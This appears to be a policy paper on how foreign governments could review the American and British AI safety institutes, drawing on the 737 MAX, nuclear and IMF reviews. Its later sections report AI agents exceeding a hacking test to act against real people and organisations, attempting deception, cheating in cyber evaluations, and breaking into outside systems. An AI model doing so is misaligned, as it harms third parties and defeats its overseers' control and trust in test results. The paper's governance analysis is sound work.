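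The experienced regulators had conflicts of interest. Europe is home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival, and China was developing a competitor to the 737. The European and Canadian regulators had also already reviewed how Boeing guarded against design errors in the MAX, so they had past work to defend. Leaving out the experienced regulators would have removed these conflicts, but also much of the team's experience in certifying airliners.

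CAPA's *US FAA* (2019) reported that the work was expected to take 90 days. It took more than five months. The team met three times in Seattle, for a total of four weeks, and split into seven groups with subjects such as Boeing's engineering practices, delegation and pilot training. It heard from FAA and Boeing staff and spent two weeks going through certification records held by Boeing. Before finishing, it let the FAA and Boeing check the factual material. A similar check would be useful in a review of an AI safety institute, because the institute and a developer could correct errors of fact without negotiating the conclusions.

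### What the reviewers found

The reviewers concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. Some FAA staff had heard of MCAS, but Boeing had scattered its description across several documents, many of them revised from documents for an older 737. Boeing did not update some of these when it extended MCAS to low speeds. The FAA received Boeing's analysis of what could go wrong too late to influence the design, and only as a summary, while important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal files.

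According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, if FAA engineers had understood MCAS, they would probably have asked for a special paper on this new way of using the stabilizer. The paper would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots move with the control column. The reviewers made this judgment after two crashes had revealed the problem, so it may overstate what the FAA would have noticed in 2016. But their evidence that the FAA lacked the relevant details doesn't depend on hindsight.

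They also doubted that the FAA office had enough experienced engineers. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft program, and some were new to the work. The FAA had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines.

Boeing employees who approved work for the FAA showed signs of "undue pressure", perhaps because of conflicting priorities. An employee with a concern had to try to settle it inside Boeing's unit before going to the FAA. The FAA already knew of the problem because its own interviews had led to a finding of undue pressure and a corrective action.

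The reviewers questioned the FAA's standards as well as how it had applied them. FAA guidance for test flights often assumed that a pilot would take one second to recognize a malfunction and three more to react. Boeing used this assumption when it designed the MAX. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, or just over one degree in four seconds, which a pilot should have been able to correct. The reviewers found no studies that supported the four-second figure, while a NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer reaction times.

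Although the team criticized other parts of the approval, it agreed that the FAA and Boeing had followed the existing rules when they treated the MAX as an update rather than a new aircraft. It had no concerns about how MCAS normally worked at high speed. It also accepted delegation as common practice worldwide, provided that the regulator supervised it properly.

Members made 12 main recommendations. They wanted the FAA to:

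1. assess each change to an existing design by its effect on the whole aircraft and its crew;
2. update old regulations and guidance;
3. recheck the MAX against the rules on flight guidance, manuals and stalls, and apply guidance consistently;
4. get involved earlier and keep track of changes to a design;
5. make sure the office overseeing Boeing had enough experienced engineers, and that Boeing's delegated staff were free of undue pressure;
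6. promote a culture that aimed first at safe products and treated compliance as a result;
7. employ more human-factors specialists and give their work more weight;
8. hold manufacturers to the industry's best methods for catching design errors;
9. bring the staff who assess how airline crews will use an aircraft into its certification;
10. document how to decide what goes into pilots' manuals, and review training;
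11. study whether training rules for maintenance and ground crews were adequate;
12. review how it assessed risk after a fatal crash, and share more safety information abroad.

These findings describe an overstretched and poorly informed regulator more than a captured one. But House and Senate investigators found an overly cozy relationship between the FAA and Boeing, according to Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification*. The foreign reviewers had been asked to improve the certification process, not to assign blame. Reviewers of the US center with a similar charter might explain why its staff missed a dangerous capability without asking whether the staff had wanted to please the developer.

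### Limits on the review

The team's charter invited recommendations from individual members. The FAA did not ask them to agree, and Hart testified that the team never measured consensus. No government could therefore block a criticism or insist on softer wording, but the FAA could treat any single recommendation as the view of one member. The team submitted observations, findings and a compilation of recommendations rather than a formal report.

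The review had no role in deciding when the MAX could fly again or in investigating the accidents. Its chairs were free to widen its scope, and did so to add the recommendation on risk and information sharing after a crash.

The reviewers also depended on what others showed them. They could not see the briefings that some FAA staff may have received on MCAS, and they could not establish how experienced the office's engineers were. They had no maintenance expertise, so they left that part of their task unresolved. International rules kept participants in the accident investigations from sharing certain information. American export controls restricted access to other material, even though the FAA had invited the reviewers and Boeing was cooperating. Reviewers of the US center could expect at least as much difficulty.

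### What the FAA and Congress did next

FAA Administrator Steve Dickson thanked the team for an "unvarnished and independent review" and promised to consider every recommendation, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). In a statement from the Office of Senator Markey, Richard Blumenthal and Edward Markey, two senators on the committee that oversees aviation, cited the findings as proof of a "failed, broken system" and called for the plane to stay grounded.

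The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing redesigned MCAS. The new version compares two sensors and pushes the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too steep. It also stops pushing while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose. The foreign reviewers deserve little credit for the redesign, because the FAA had told Boeing soon after the first crash to fix the software.

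The review had more influence on how the FAA checked the redesign. In its response to the recommendations, the FAA wrote that it had addressed the review's findings by getting more closely involved and delegating no findings of compliance to Boeing. It brought in outside human-factors specialists and audited Boeing's software development jointly with the European regulator. But the FAA classed ten of the 12 recommendations as matters for future policy, most of which would need further research and coordination with other authorities.

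The following month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed several of the weaknesses the reviewers had described. According to *Division V*, a summary from the Office of Senator Cantwell, the law barred the FAA from delegating work on critical safety features until the agency had checked the assumptions about pilots' behavior. It gave the FAA responsibility for approving the Boeing employees who act on the agency's behalf, and created penalties for managers who harass or threaten them. New FAA employees with supervisory duties could not oversee a former employer for a year. For two years, manufacturers could not use former FAA officials who had overseen them to represent them before the agency. The law also banned bonuses to FAA staff for meeting certification deadlines.

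The law authorized nearly $275 million over five years for oversight and safety programs, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020).

One clause required the FAA to tell Congress how far it had carried out the recommendations of the international team and other investigators, and to explain any it rejected. The foreign reviewers could not require this themselves. Legislators in Washington or London could similarly require an AI safety institute to respond to a foreign review's recommendations, even if the reviewing governments had little influence.

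It is hard to say how much of the law Congress would have passed without the review, because congressional committees, the accident investigators and the Transportation Department's inspector general had all examined the same failures. *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reports that in February 2021, after the law had passed, the inspector general concluded that "much work remains" and made 14 further recommendations. AviationPros' *FAA Response to 737 MAX Crash Report Preserves Boeing’s Big Role* says the FAA promised to educate Boeing's managers about undue pressure while leaving much of the certification work with the company.

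### Why other regulators had leverage

The FAA needed the foreign regulators when it invited them to join the team, because it could let American airlines fly the MAX again but could not make other countries accept the plane. China and the European Union had grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on March 13, 2019, and the plane was grounded worldwide by the time the foreign regulators joined, as The Hill's *Multiple countries join US-led panel probing Boeing 737 Max certification* reported.

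Foreign regulators usually follow the FAA's lead. Hart pointed out that when mechanical faults grounded the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 in 1979 and the Boeing 787 in 2013, the United States was the main country deciding when they could return. The MAX was different because the danger arose from how the pilots and aircraft interacted. One Lion Air crew handled the failure, but the next day another crew on the same plane could not, and it crashed. Every country that trains and licenses pilots therefore had a reason to decide for itself when the MAX could return.

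The authorities kept this power throughout, and even a country that builds no aircraft could keep the MAX out of its airspace. Each authority assessed the redesign itself, using the same Boeing data as the FAA. According to the FAA, officials from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union spent nine days in 2020 jointly evaluating the new pilot training.

No public document shows that the FAA set up the review to win back foreign approval, and Hart attributed the review to the industry's safety culture. Both motives may have played a part. But the FAA was trying to reassure regulators whose decisions would affect Boeing's sales, and refusing to hear them would have undermined that effort.

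### How AI testing differs from aircraft certification

Aviation regulators work from detailed and partly harmonized rules, so the reviewers could take a numbered regulation on stalls or crew alerts and check whether the FAA had applied it to the MAX. The Network's points of consensus on AI evaluation are much more general, so reviewers of the US center would first have to agree on most of their criteria.

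The aviation team's first recommendation was to revise a harmonized approach that other authorities also used, so the reviewers could see faults in rules they shared. This gives some reason to think that officials who use the same software and methods as an AI safety institute could also find faults in them, though the aviation reviewers had the advantage of knowing that the approach had failed.

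Certification also legally requires a manufacturer to submit plans, safety analyses and signed statements of compliance, so the reviewers could see which documents Boeing had failed to update. However, Boeing had left its safety assessment of the whole aircraft out of its submission. The reviewers heard that the authorities had agreed to this, but could find no separate record of the agreement. An AI safety institute that tests models under voluntary agreements has no comparable list of documents that a developer must submit or that its own staff must complete, so reviewers might be unable to tell whether a record was missing or had never been required.

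Nearly five years passed between Boeing's application to certify the MAX and the FAA's approval. An institute may have only weeks to test an AI model before release, and the developer may replace that model before a five-month review ends. The findings could still improve the institute's next test, but would come too late to affect that model's release.

The aviation reviewers knew where to start because of the crashes. Investigators had flight data and wreckage, and within three days of the second crash the FAA had evidence of a possible link between the two. Reviewers could then work backward from MCAS to the documents that described it. A failure by an AI safety institute may not leave such evidence. The Australian government, for instance, did not know about the OpenAI agent's intrusion until the company reported it. Without a known failure, reviewers would have to pick a sample of tests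 and might miss the relevant one.

A visible disaster also creates political pressure for a review. The MAX case gives no evidence that the FAA would have opened its approval to foreign regulators without the fatal crashes. Foreign review of AI safety institutes would be a poor safeguard if governments had to wait for hundreds of deaths before starting it.

Aviation and AI differ most in market approval. An airliner needs permission to operate in each country, and foreign authorities often rely on the FAA's certificate when they grant it. The EU can restrict AI models under its AI Act, but most states have no routine process for approving a frontier model, and neither the American nor the British institute issues a certificate that other states could refuse to recognize. A government that distrusts the US center's tests can say so, or decline to buy the model for its own departments. Neither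 step would put the center under the kind of pressure that the FAA faced in 2019. That could change if foreign regulators began to accept an institute's test results in place of their own checks.

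## Whether the United States and United Kingdom would accept review

The FAA invited foreign regulators only after two fatal crashes. But international teams have also examined American and British public bodies when no disaster had prompted them to, and those cases better indicate what the two governments might accept.

A government can agree to some parts of a review and refuse others. It can decide separately whether to admit the reviewers, open records to them, let them publish, and respond to their recommendations. In 2008 Britain admitted the OECD's bribery examiners but left many of their questions unanswered. It later changed its law on several points they had raised.

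### The nuclear review of 2010

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants. In October 2010, 14 regulators from other countries spent two weeks examining its work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that sets nuclear safety standards, organized this review. The IAEA carries out such missions on request, and its *Safety Experts Review U.S. Nuclear Safety Regulations* (2010) describes them as "peer reviews, not inspections or audits".

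The NRC had asked for the review in 2007, to show its commitment to safety and to sharing information with other countries. Its announcement mentioned no accident and no foreign demand. The example of other countries probably helped. Britain had hosted its first mission in March 2006, according to NEI Magazine, and France, Japan, Canada and Mexico had also hosted missions by 2010. The NRC had also been sending its own staff abroad as reviewers, which would have made it awkward to refuse a review itself. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Report to the United States of America* (2011) mentions seven NRC officials with this experience on the board that prepared for the visit.

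The NRC had a large say in the scope. After talks with its top managers, the mission was to cover operating power plants, emergency preparedness, the overlap between safety and security, and selected policy issues. The two sides also discussed who should be on the team.

Three months before the visit, the NRC sent the reviewers a self-assessment and background documents that take 36 pages of the report to list. The reviewers interviewed staff, observed an emergency exercise and watched NRC inspectors at work. This openness was less risky for the NRC than it would be for an AI safety institute, because the NRC already published its inspection procedures and its reports on individual plants. It could also legally demand proprietary information from plant operators, so it had no reason to fear that an offended company would stop sharing.

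Most of the findings were favorable, but the reviewers noted that American operators had been slower than many foreign ones to upgrade their equipment voluntarily. They also noted that the United States did not require operators to carry out their own comprehensive safety reviews at regular intervals, although other countries generally did.

The team also had to judge whether the NRC was independent, as reviewers of the US center would have to judge the center's independence. It concluded that the NRC was independent and listed its evidence. A 1974 law had separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. The five commissioners served staggered terms, and no more than three could belong to one party. The president could not direct their decisions and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Commissioners and staff could testify to Congress without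 approval from the rest of the administration.

The US center would fail most of these tests. It belongs to a department that promotes industry, and White House officials have ordered it to stop publishing. Reviewers could establish this much from public sources. However, the IAEA team's list deals mainly with law and appointments, and a body with strong legal protections can still defer to the companies it oversees.

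Nine days before the team began work, the NRC (2010) promised to publish the final report, and it did so in March 2011. The report asks readers not to compare its number of recommendations with the numbers for other countries. This request makes publication less embarrassing for the host.

The NRC kept the right to decide which recommendations to follow, but it had agreed to a second visit. A team returned in 2014 and also examined the American response to the Fukushima nuclear accident (IAEA 2014). The team's report lists findings from 2010 that were still open, so other regulators would notice if the NRC rejected a recommendation.

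### The financial review of 2010

The United States took longer to accept a review of its financial system. The IMF and the World Bank began their joint assessments in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. Assessors test how a country's banks would cope with a severe recession, compare its regulation with international standards, and examine its plans for handling a crisis. More than 120 countries took part before the United States did, according to IMF (2010), and the United States was the last G7 country to join.

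The US government agreed in principle to the assessment before the crash of 2008. IMF's *United States* (2006), a routine report on the American economy, records that Treasury and Federal Reserve officials were "open to participating", which the Fund's staff had long recommended. A Treasury statement reposted by DerivSource also dates the commitment to 2006. The next year's report, IMF's *United States* (2007), said that systemic risks appeared low and that the assessment would start in late 2009. Officials said they could not begin earlier because they were behind schedule on new rules for bank capital.

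Christopher Towe, who led the assessment, gave a later date in the IMF's *Transcript of a Press Briefing* (2010). He said the United States had committed about two years before, after several years of discussion. The government may have agreed in principle in 2006 and made a firm decision around 2008. Towe thought officials wanted to show support for a multilateral effort, and mentioned that the G20 had recently committed to the program. The crisis may have made it harder to withdraw. Overworked officials could also have used it as an excuse to postpone, and Towe praised them for not doing so.

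The Bretton Woods Project's *IFI financial sector assessments of limited use* (2009) describes an internal evaluation that criticized the program for being voluntary, because countries that might have benefited had gone unassessed. The Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the IMF and the World Bank, took this as a reference to the United States.

The American authorities gave the team much more access to officials than to records. Towe's team of 17 IMF staff and ten outside experts held more than 150 meetings and met the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve. But the regulators shared no confidential information on individual banks because they did not think they had the authority to do so, and the team had to run its stress tests on published data.

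These tests suggested that banks would need another $41 billion in capital if the economy performed as expected, and close to $80 billion if conditions worsened. A journalist asked whether the weaker banks should raise money. Towe replied that the team had to be "humble", since it lacked the detailed data needed to recommend that.

Officials at the US center could likewise say that their agreements with developers forbid them to share records. Reviewers would then have less information than the IMF team had, because American banks publish detailed accounts every quarter, while developers choose much of what they reveal about their models. The center has also published little about its tests of American models.

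The IMF program's rules set much of the scope. The IMF's *United States Financial System Stability Assessment* (2010) explains that these assessments cover a financial system as a whole and leave out risks specific to individual institutions. American officials also had some influence. The Treasury said the IMF was conducting the assessment jointly with the Treasury and the supervisors, who supplied self-assessments against four sets of international standards.

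The American government did not try to hide the results. According to the IMF's *Press Release No. 10/197* (2010), it asked for the release of 11 of the team's papers in May 2010, before the main report was ready. The main report, published in late July, blamed "critical shortcomings and gaps" in regulation for letting risks build up and said Congress could have gone further with regulatory reform.

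By then Congress had already passed its main financial reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, and Towe called the timing "unfortunate". Much of the act matched the team's advice, but it is hard to tell whether the advice had any influence, since American officials had found many of the same faults. The team made little progress on its recommendation to merge overlapping regulators, and the number of federal agencies overseeing finance went up. Its members repeatedly asked why the government could not be bolder, and officials typically answered that the system's history made it hard to change.

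### What leads a government to agree

A crisis best explains the 737 MAX review, but neither of the 2010 reviews began with one. The NRC requested its review when its industry was not in crisis, and the Treasury had agreed to the IMF assessment while bankers were still doing well. A crisis can also lead to a purely domestic response. After OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in 2026, the American government demanded more information from developers but did not invite foreigners to examine the US center.

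Reciprocity fits the 2010 cases better. The NRC had reviewed other countries' regulators, and the United States had become the only G7 country without an IMF assessment. Neither government body gave this as its reason, so the evidence is circumstantial. The United States also took about seven years to agree to the IMF program and another three to begin. AI safety institutes have no such program yet, and a state would have to volunteer first. If Japan, Canada and Singapore reviewed one another's institutes, they would learn how to do it and give Britain and the United States an example to follow or reject.

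In all three American cases, the host had some control over the review's scope. The FAA wrote its reviewers' charter, the NRC negotiated the subjects, and the financial regulators withheld data on individual banks. This control doesn't explain why the government agreed when it did, because it could have had similar terms earlier. But any consent may well depend on such control. Non-host states would have to decide which limits they could tolerate. If unreleased models were excluded, reviewers could still examine how an institute handled older ones. But they could learn almost nothing about capture without examining the institute's contacts with developers.

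Market access was a factor only in the 737 MAX case. Britain's first nuclear review mission is a weaker parallel, because the government wanted to assess whether its regulator was ready to license new reactor designs. The European Union could create a similar motive for AI safety institutes by giving less weight to tests from those that refused a review, but it has not proposed this.

These cases make consent look easier than it is, because reviews that governments quietly refused leave few documents. The NRC is also an unusual host because it was independent enough to seek a review on its own, while the US center would need approval from the Commerce Department and probably the White House.

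### The American position

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. But the Trump administration does accept technical meetings that its own officials help to run. The US center hosted the other members of the Network in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST said in February 2026 that the center participated in the Network partly to "counter authoritarian influence".

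US secrecy about testing is a more immediate obstacle to a review. CBS News reported that the White House had still not released its voluntary testing framework by September 10, 2026. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that groups from the left and the right wanted it published, and that the companies that had read it were the big ones. Foreign reviewers could not check whether the center had followed the framework without being allowed to read it.

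The White House has also taken more control over who can use the models. In July, sources told CNBC that the government was deciding which organizations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The White House said participation was voluntary, but reviewers who wanted to repeat a test on a restricted model might still need its permission as well as the developer's.

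In October the administration became somewhat more willing to regulate. On October 9 its new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times, although President Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements. Days later, news came that developers could again share unreleased models with Britain. These changes affect what companies must report or may share, but they don't let outsiders examine a government body.

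The United States then stayed out of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Some American developers thus accepted some international scrutiny that their government did not endorse. The call covers companies' models, not the institutes that test them, so the government's absence is little direct evidence of whether it would accept a review of the US center.

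On November 23 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Kratsios's statement to the Security Council suggests that the US administration would resist a strong version of such a framework.

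*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that the European Union has renewed its push for a global agreement after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. The EU had failed to persuade Trump, but European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen now sees Congress as a possible, though slow, partner for such talks.

The United States is more likely to agree to admit reviewers than to any of the other three decisions, though it would probably admit only a small group from friendly institutes. The Network already brings these people together, and the administration could present the visit as an exchange of methods and a way to spread American practice. A formal review under the United Nations seems very unlikely while Trump is president.

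The center would probably refuse to open most of its records. Files on American models contain trade secrets, and part of the government's cyber testing is classified. Its files on Chinese models such as DeepSeek's would be easier to share, since anyone can download those models and the findings suit American policy. Reviewers could learn from them how thorough the center's methods are, but they would need the American files too to tell whether it treats American companies more gently.

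Publication of a review's findings looks even less likely. Officials who stopped the center from publishing its own research have little reason to let foreigners publish criticism of it. They might accept a short joint statement on testing methods, but it would not report what the reviewers found.

The administration could promise to consider recommendations, as the NRC did, and give up almost nothing by doing so. Congress would probably have to pass a law to require public answers, as it did for the FAA in 2020. Members of Congress have already asked why the center stopped publishing, so some might support such a law. But the president could veto it, and requiring replies would achieve little if no reviewers had seen the files.

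### The British position

Britain is more open to international rules than the United States. At the United Nations, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue common safety standards (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). The UK institute coordinates the Network. It also has some practice in disclosing its mistakes, having published a report on an incident of its own.

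Despite this enthusiasm, Britain joined the United States in February 2025 in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Supporting common standards for companies also commits the government to very little scrutiny of its own institute, and no British minister appears to have offered to have the institute reviewed.

Britain could also lose access to developers' models. Butcher reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately before the White House let developers resume sharing models with the institute. British officials would not want to endanger that access by showing a developer's documents to a foreign review team. The government is still willing to criticize developers in public. In a speech planned for the day after the news broke, Narayan was to warn that they must strengthen their security and could not regulate themselves. Criticizing companies in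 general is safer than handing over one company's files, but it does show some independence.

Britain might well agree to admit reviewers, as it has for its nuclear regulator and its financial system. A government that wants other countries to accept common standards in 2027, the year of the UN secretary-general's deadline, would also gain credibility by going first.

Britain could probably open some of its institute's records as well. Staff declarations, internal rules, the reasons for choosing tests and the history of a report's drafts belong to the institute, although drafts may quote confidential results. Ministers would have to ask developers before sharing technical findings or the terms of an agreement, and might ask Washington too. If OpenAI or Anthropic objected, the government would probably side with the company to protect its access. A review would then be weakest where the institute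 depends most on developers, unless Britain negotiated permission to share this material in its next round of agreements with them.

Britain would accept publication of a review more easily than the United States would, because the UK institute already publishes much of its work. The British government would want to correct factual errors and remove sensitive details first. Reviewers could agree to that if the published report showed where material was missing, and if the institute could not delete a finding merely because it was embarrassing.

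A written response is the easiest of the four for Britain. The Commons committee that in November criticized the institute's lack of legal powers could question ministers about any recommendation they rejected. Ministers might find it harder to act on the reviewers' findings. If reviewers concluded that the institute depended too heavily on developers' goodwill, Parliament would have to give it a legal right to test models, possibly against the opposition of the companies and the American government.

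## Who should sit on a review team

Britain might let foreign reviewers into its institute, and the United States might admit a few from friendly countries. Their findings would depend partly on who was on the team. The American and British institutes could review each other, or non-host states could supply the whole team. A mixed team could draw most of its members from non-host states and the rest from the host state not under review. An international body could also run reviews with permanent staff and experts on loan from governments.

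### How other systems treat states without the industry

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, countries with no reactors help review countries that have dozens. Each member reports on its own nuclear safety, and the others question it. According to the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023), the members divide into groups, each of which should include at least four countries with operating nuclear installations. The members first rank these countries by number of installations. If there are six groups, the top six countries go into different groups, and the members draw lots to place the rest of the ranked countries. Countries without installations then join the groups in alphabetical order, starting from a random letter.

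One stated aim of this arrangement is for countries without installations to play "a full part". They can send written questions to any other member, and they help agree the report on every country in their group. A group's chair and other officers never come from countries in that group. The rapporteur, who drafts the reports, should have no personal or national interest in those countries.

The convention puts less pressure on the country under review than these rules suggest. That country belongs to the group that reviews it, and it can block any "challenge", such as a weakness to fix, because the group must agree on challenges by consensus. The group's reports go only to the convention's members, and the published summary names no country. GAO's *Nuclear Safety*, a 2010 study by the US Congress's auditors, recorded concerns about limited public access and about countries that lacked the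 resources to take part fully.

The Network could copy the grouping but not the rule about four experienced countries, because only two of its members host frontier developers. It could count testing experience instead. Eight of the ten members ran a model in at least one of the three joint tests, which is enough to put four in each of two groups. If the United States and Britain were in different groups, four members without frontier developers would review each of them.

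The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sends auditors to examine national aviation authorities. The auditors come from many countries and train in a common method, so a country does not need an aircraft industry to supply an auditor. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes ICAO's oversight as covering five areas of regulation, such as aviation legislation, and three of implementation, such as licensing. ICAO can also require a state to provide information about its safety oversight. It leaves punishment to other states. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country falls short of ICAO standards. Auditors who apply the same checklist everywhere have less room to go easy on a powerful state, but no comparable checklist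 exists for AI safety institutes.

Trager and colleagues proposed a similar body for AI. Their International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions rather than companies, by checking whether each state had adopted agreed standards and could enforce them. Other states would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified jurisdictions. States without frontier developers would sit on the board alongside frontier states and representatives of technical and civil society groups, and could have the organization monitor companies for them if they lacked the staff.

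The proposal also addresses host states' likely fear that a foreign review would expose technological secrets. Some states are believed to have used the IAEA to discover such secrets, and Trager and colleagues warn that states might try the same with AI. They would therefore leave direct contact with companies mainly to national regulators. A review of an AI safety institute could similarly reduce this risk by examining the institute's records and not the developers' models. However, a state could be certified on the basis of its laws even while its institute softened its findings.

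### Scoring the four teams

The scores below are judgments on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). They assume that the team wants to examine an institute's dealings with developers as well as its tests. British and American consent have separate scores because the two governments' positions differ so much.

| Team | Expertise | Access | Standing | British consent | American consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
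| United States and Britain review each other | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Non-host states alone | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Mixed team | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| International body with seconded experts | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

**The United States and Britain.** These two institutes have the most experience with unreleased models. The UK institute, AISI, says they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in 2024. They score 4 rather than 5 for expertise because they share tools and methods, and so perhaps blind spots. They also score 4 for access. An April 2024 agreement provides for sharing access to models and transferring staff, but the White House showed in September 2026 that it could interrupt Britain's access with a request.

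Their weak point is standing, which scores 2. Britain would risk that access by criticizing the US center, and both institutes need the goodwill of the same developers. They are also close colleagues. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) lists the US center among the partners with which the UK institute has built up its experience. Other countries would have good reason to doubt a favorable report from either about the other. This team would get consent most easily because it could build on the existing exchange of staff. Britain gets 4, and the United States gets 3 because its officials might still refuse to open records or publish the findings.

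A team from **non-host states alone** gets 3 for expertise. It could include auditors, and evaluators from Singapore or Australia, but probably nobody who had tested an unreleased frontier model. It gets 2 for access because it would depend on the host for every record, and an American order based on nationality could bar all its members from a model. It gets 3 for standing. Canada and France showed in 2008 that officials can criticize another state bluntly, but most non-host governments depend on the United States. Britain might agree to this team (3), especially if it wanted support for common standards. The Trump administration almost certainly would not (1).

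**A mixed team.** This team gets 5 for expertise, because evaluators from the other host state would fill the main gap. Access improves only to 3. When Britain was under review, American members could still use an American model that foreigners could not, but the rest of the team would have to take their word for what they saw. Standing gets 4, since a host could not easily dismiss the report as the work of people who had never tested a frontier model. It does not get 5 because the non-host members would still depend on the United States. Britain would probably find this team as acceptable as an American one (4). The United States might prefer it to a team with no British members, but would still object to outsiders reading its files (2).

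**An international body.** Expertise gets 4 because permanent reviewers would learn from each review and experts on loan would keep the body's knowledge current, though the score would be lower in the first year or two. Access gets 3 because the body could agree confidentiality rules once and reuse them, but would still depend on what states allowed. Standing gets 4 if no host state controls the reviewers' pay or promotion. Trager and colleagues cite research suggesting that a permanent secretariat independent of member states makes an organization more credible and effective.

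In 2024 Adan and colleagues suggested a different kind of secretariat for the Network, with permanent seats for the most developed institutes, probably the American and British ones, and one to three rotating members. That arrangement might suit a body that organizes joint research. If the secretariat also ran reviews, the two institutes would have lasting influence over their own reviewers, and the score for standing would fall to about 2.

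Britain might accept a permanent body as part of a wider agreement on AI (3), but the Trump administration has rejected centralized international control of AI (1). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes an international agency that could grow out of the Network in stages, but estimates that building such institutions may take years or decades.

A team's lowest score matters more than its total, because good experts are no use if the host keeps them out. For a review of the UK institute, the mixed team and the international body both have a lowest score of 3, but governments could assemble a mixed team now. For a review of the US center, the mixed team and a British team tie at 2. The US government would be more likely to admit the British team, but fewer people would believe its report. One option is for the British team to bring two or three observers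 from states without frontier developers, who could become full members for the next review.

### Whether host experts would dominate a mixed team

The mixed team scores high on expertise because of a few members, whom the others might struggle to challenge. An American evaluator reviewing the UK institute might also have a motive to be lenient, because British staff could review the US center the following year.

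A chair from a non-host state would help, because the chair controls the agenda, the interviews and the first draft. But the chair's nationality may matter less than it seems. An American former FAA official led the 737 MAX review, and its findings were still severe.

If the report had to print any member's dissent, host experts could not quietly remove a finding. The nuclear convention's country reports record points of disagreement, though the public does not see them. The 737 MAX team collected individual recommendations without seeking consensus. However, a government could quote a published dissent to dismiss everyone else's conclusion. Publishing dissents also would not help a member who knows too little to realize that an explanation is wrong.

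Dividing up the work would probably do more. Non-host auditors could lead the review of emails, drafts and conflicts of interest, which host experts understand no better than they do. Whenever a technical explanation cleared the institute of blame, an evaluator from a non-host state would have to confirm it using the transcripts. A team of eight might therefore have two evaluators from the other host state, two from non-host states, a security specialist, two auditors and a lawyer as chair. The team could also recruit evaluators from universities or nonprofits, though some have worked for developers or rely on them for access.

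### A worked example: the UK institute's incident

In August 2026 the UK institute disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organizations while it was testing their hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran the test 122 times with seven models, and agents went beyond the task in ten runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some involved attempts to deceive people. The institute found no resulting real-world harm.

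Staff had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities. The institute admitted that it had not reconsidered the risks of internet access quickly enough as models improved. It had also misconfigured the task in some runs and had no monitoring designed to watch the test in progress. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around October 1, after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

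This was an unusually frank account, but the institute was writing about itself. It had a reason to blame the models, which would protect its own reputation, and a reason to blame its own set-up, which would please the developers it relies on. The published version blames both. Reviewers would want to know whether the balance of blame changed between drafts, and who had commented on them.

The institute also said it intended to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review. The two were still discussing its scope. METR could probably judge the technical failures better than most governments. Reviewers from other states might be better placed to question the institute's parent department and get an official reply.

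Reviewers could begin with public documents. The agents' actions began on July 25, and the institute ended the runs on July 28, within an hour of the first security alert, so some actions may have gone unnoticed for up to three days. On July 21, the institute had published a finding that models cheated in all its cyber evaluations, and reviewers could ask whether anyone then reconsidered the agents' internet access.

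The table sets out the main questions for a review. Its last column assumes that the institute has agreed to open the records.

| Question | Records needed | Expertise | What non-host reviewers could do unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved internet access, and when did anyone last reconsider it? | Risk assessments, approvals, emails | Audit | Nearly all of it |
| Had staff seen warning signs? | Earlier transcripts, internal discussion of cheating | Audit and frontier testing | Trace who knew what, but not judge how serious each sign was |
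| How long did the actions go unnoticed? | Security alerts, network logs | Incident response | All of it |
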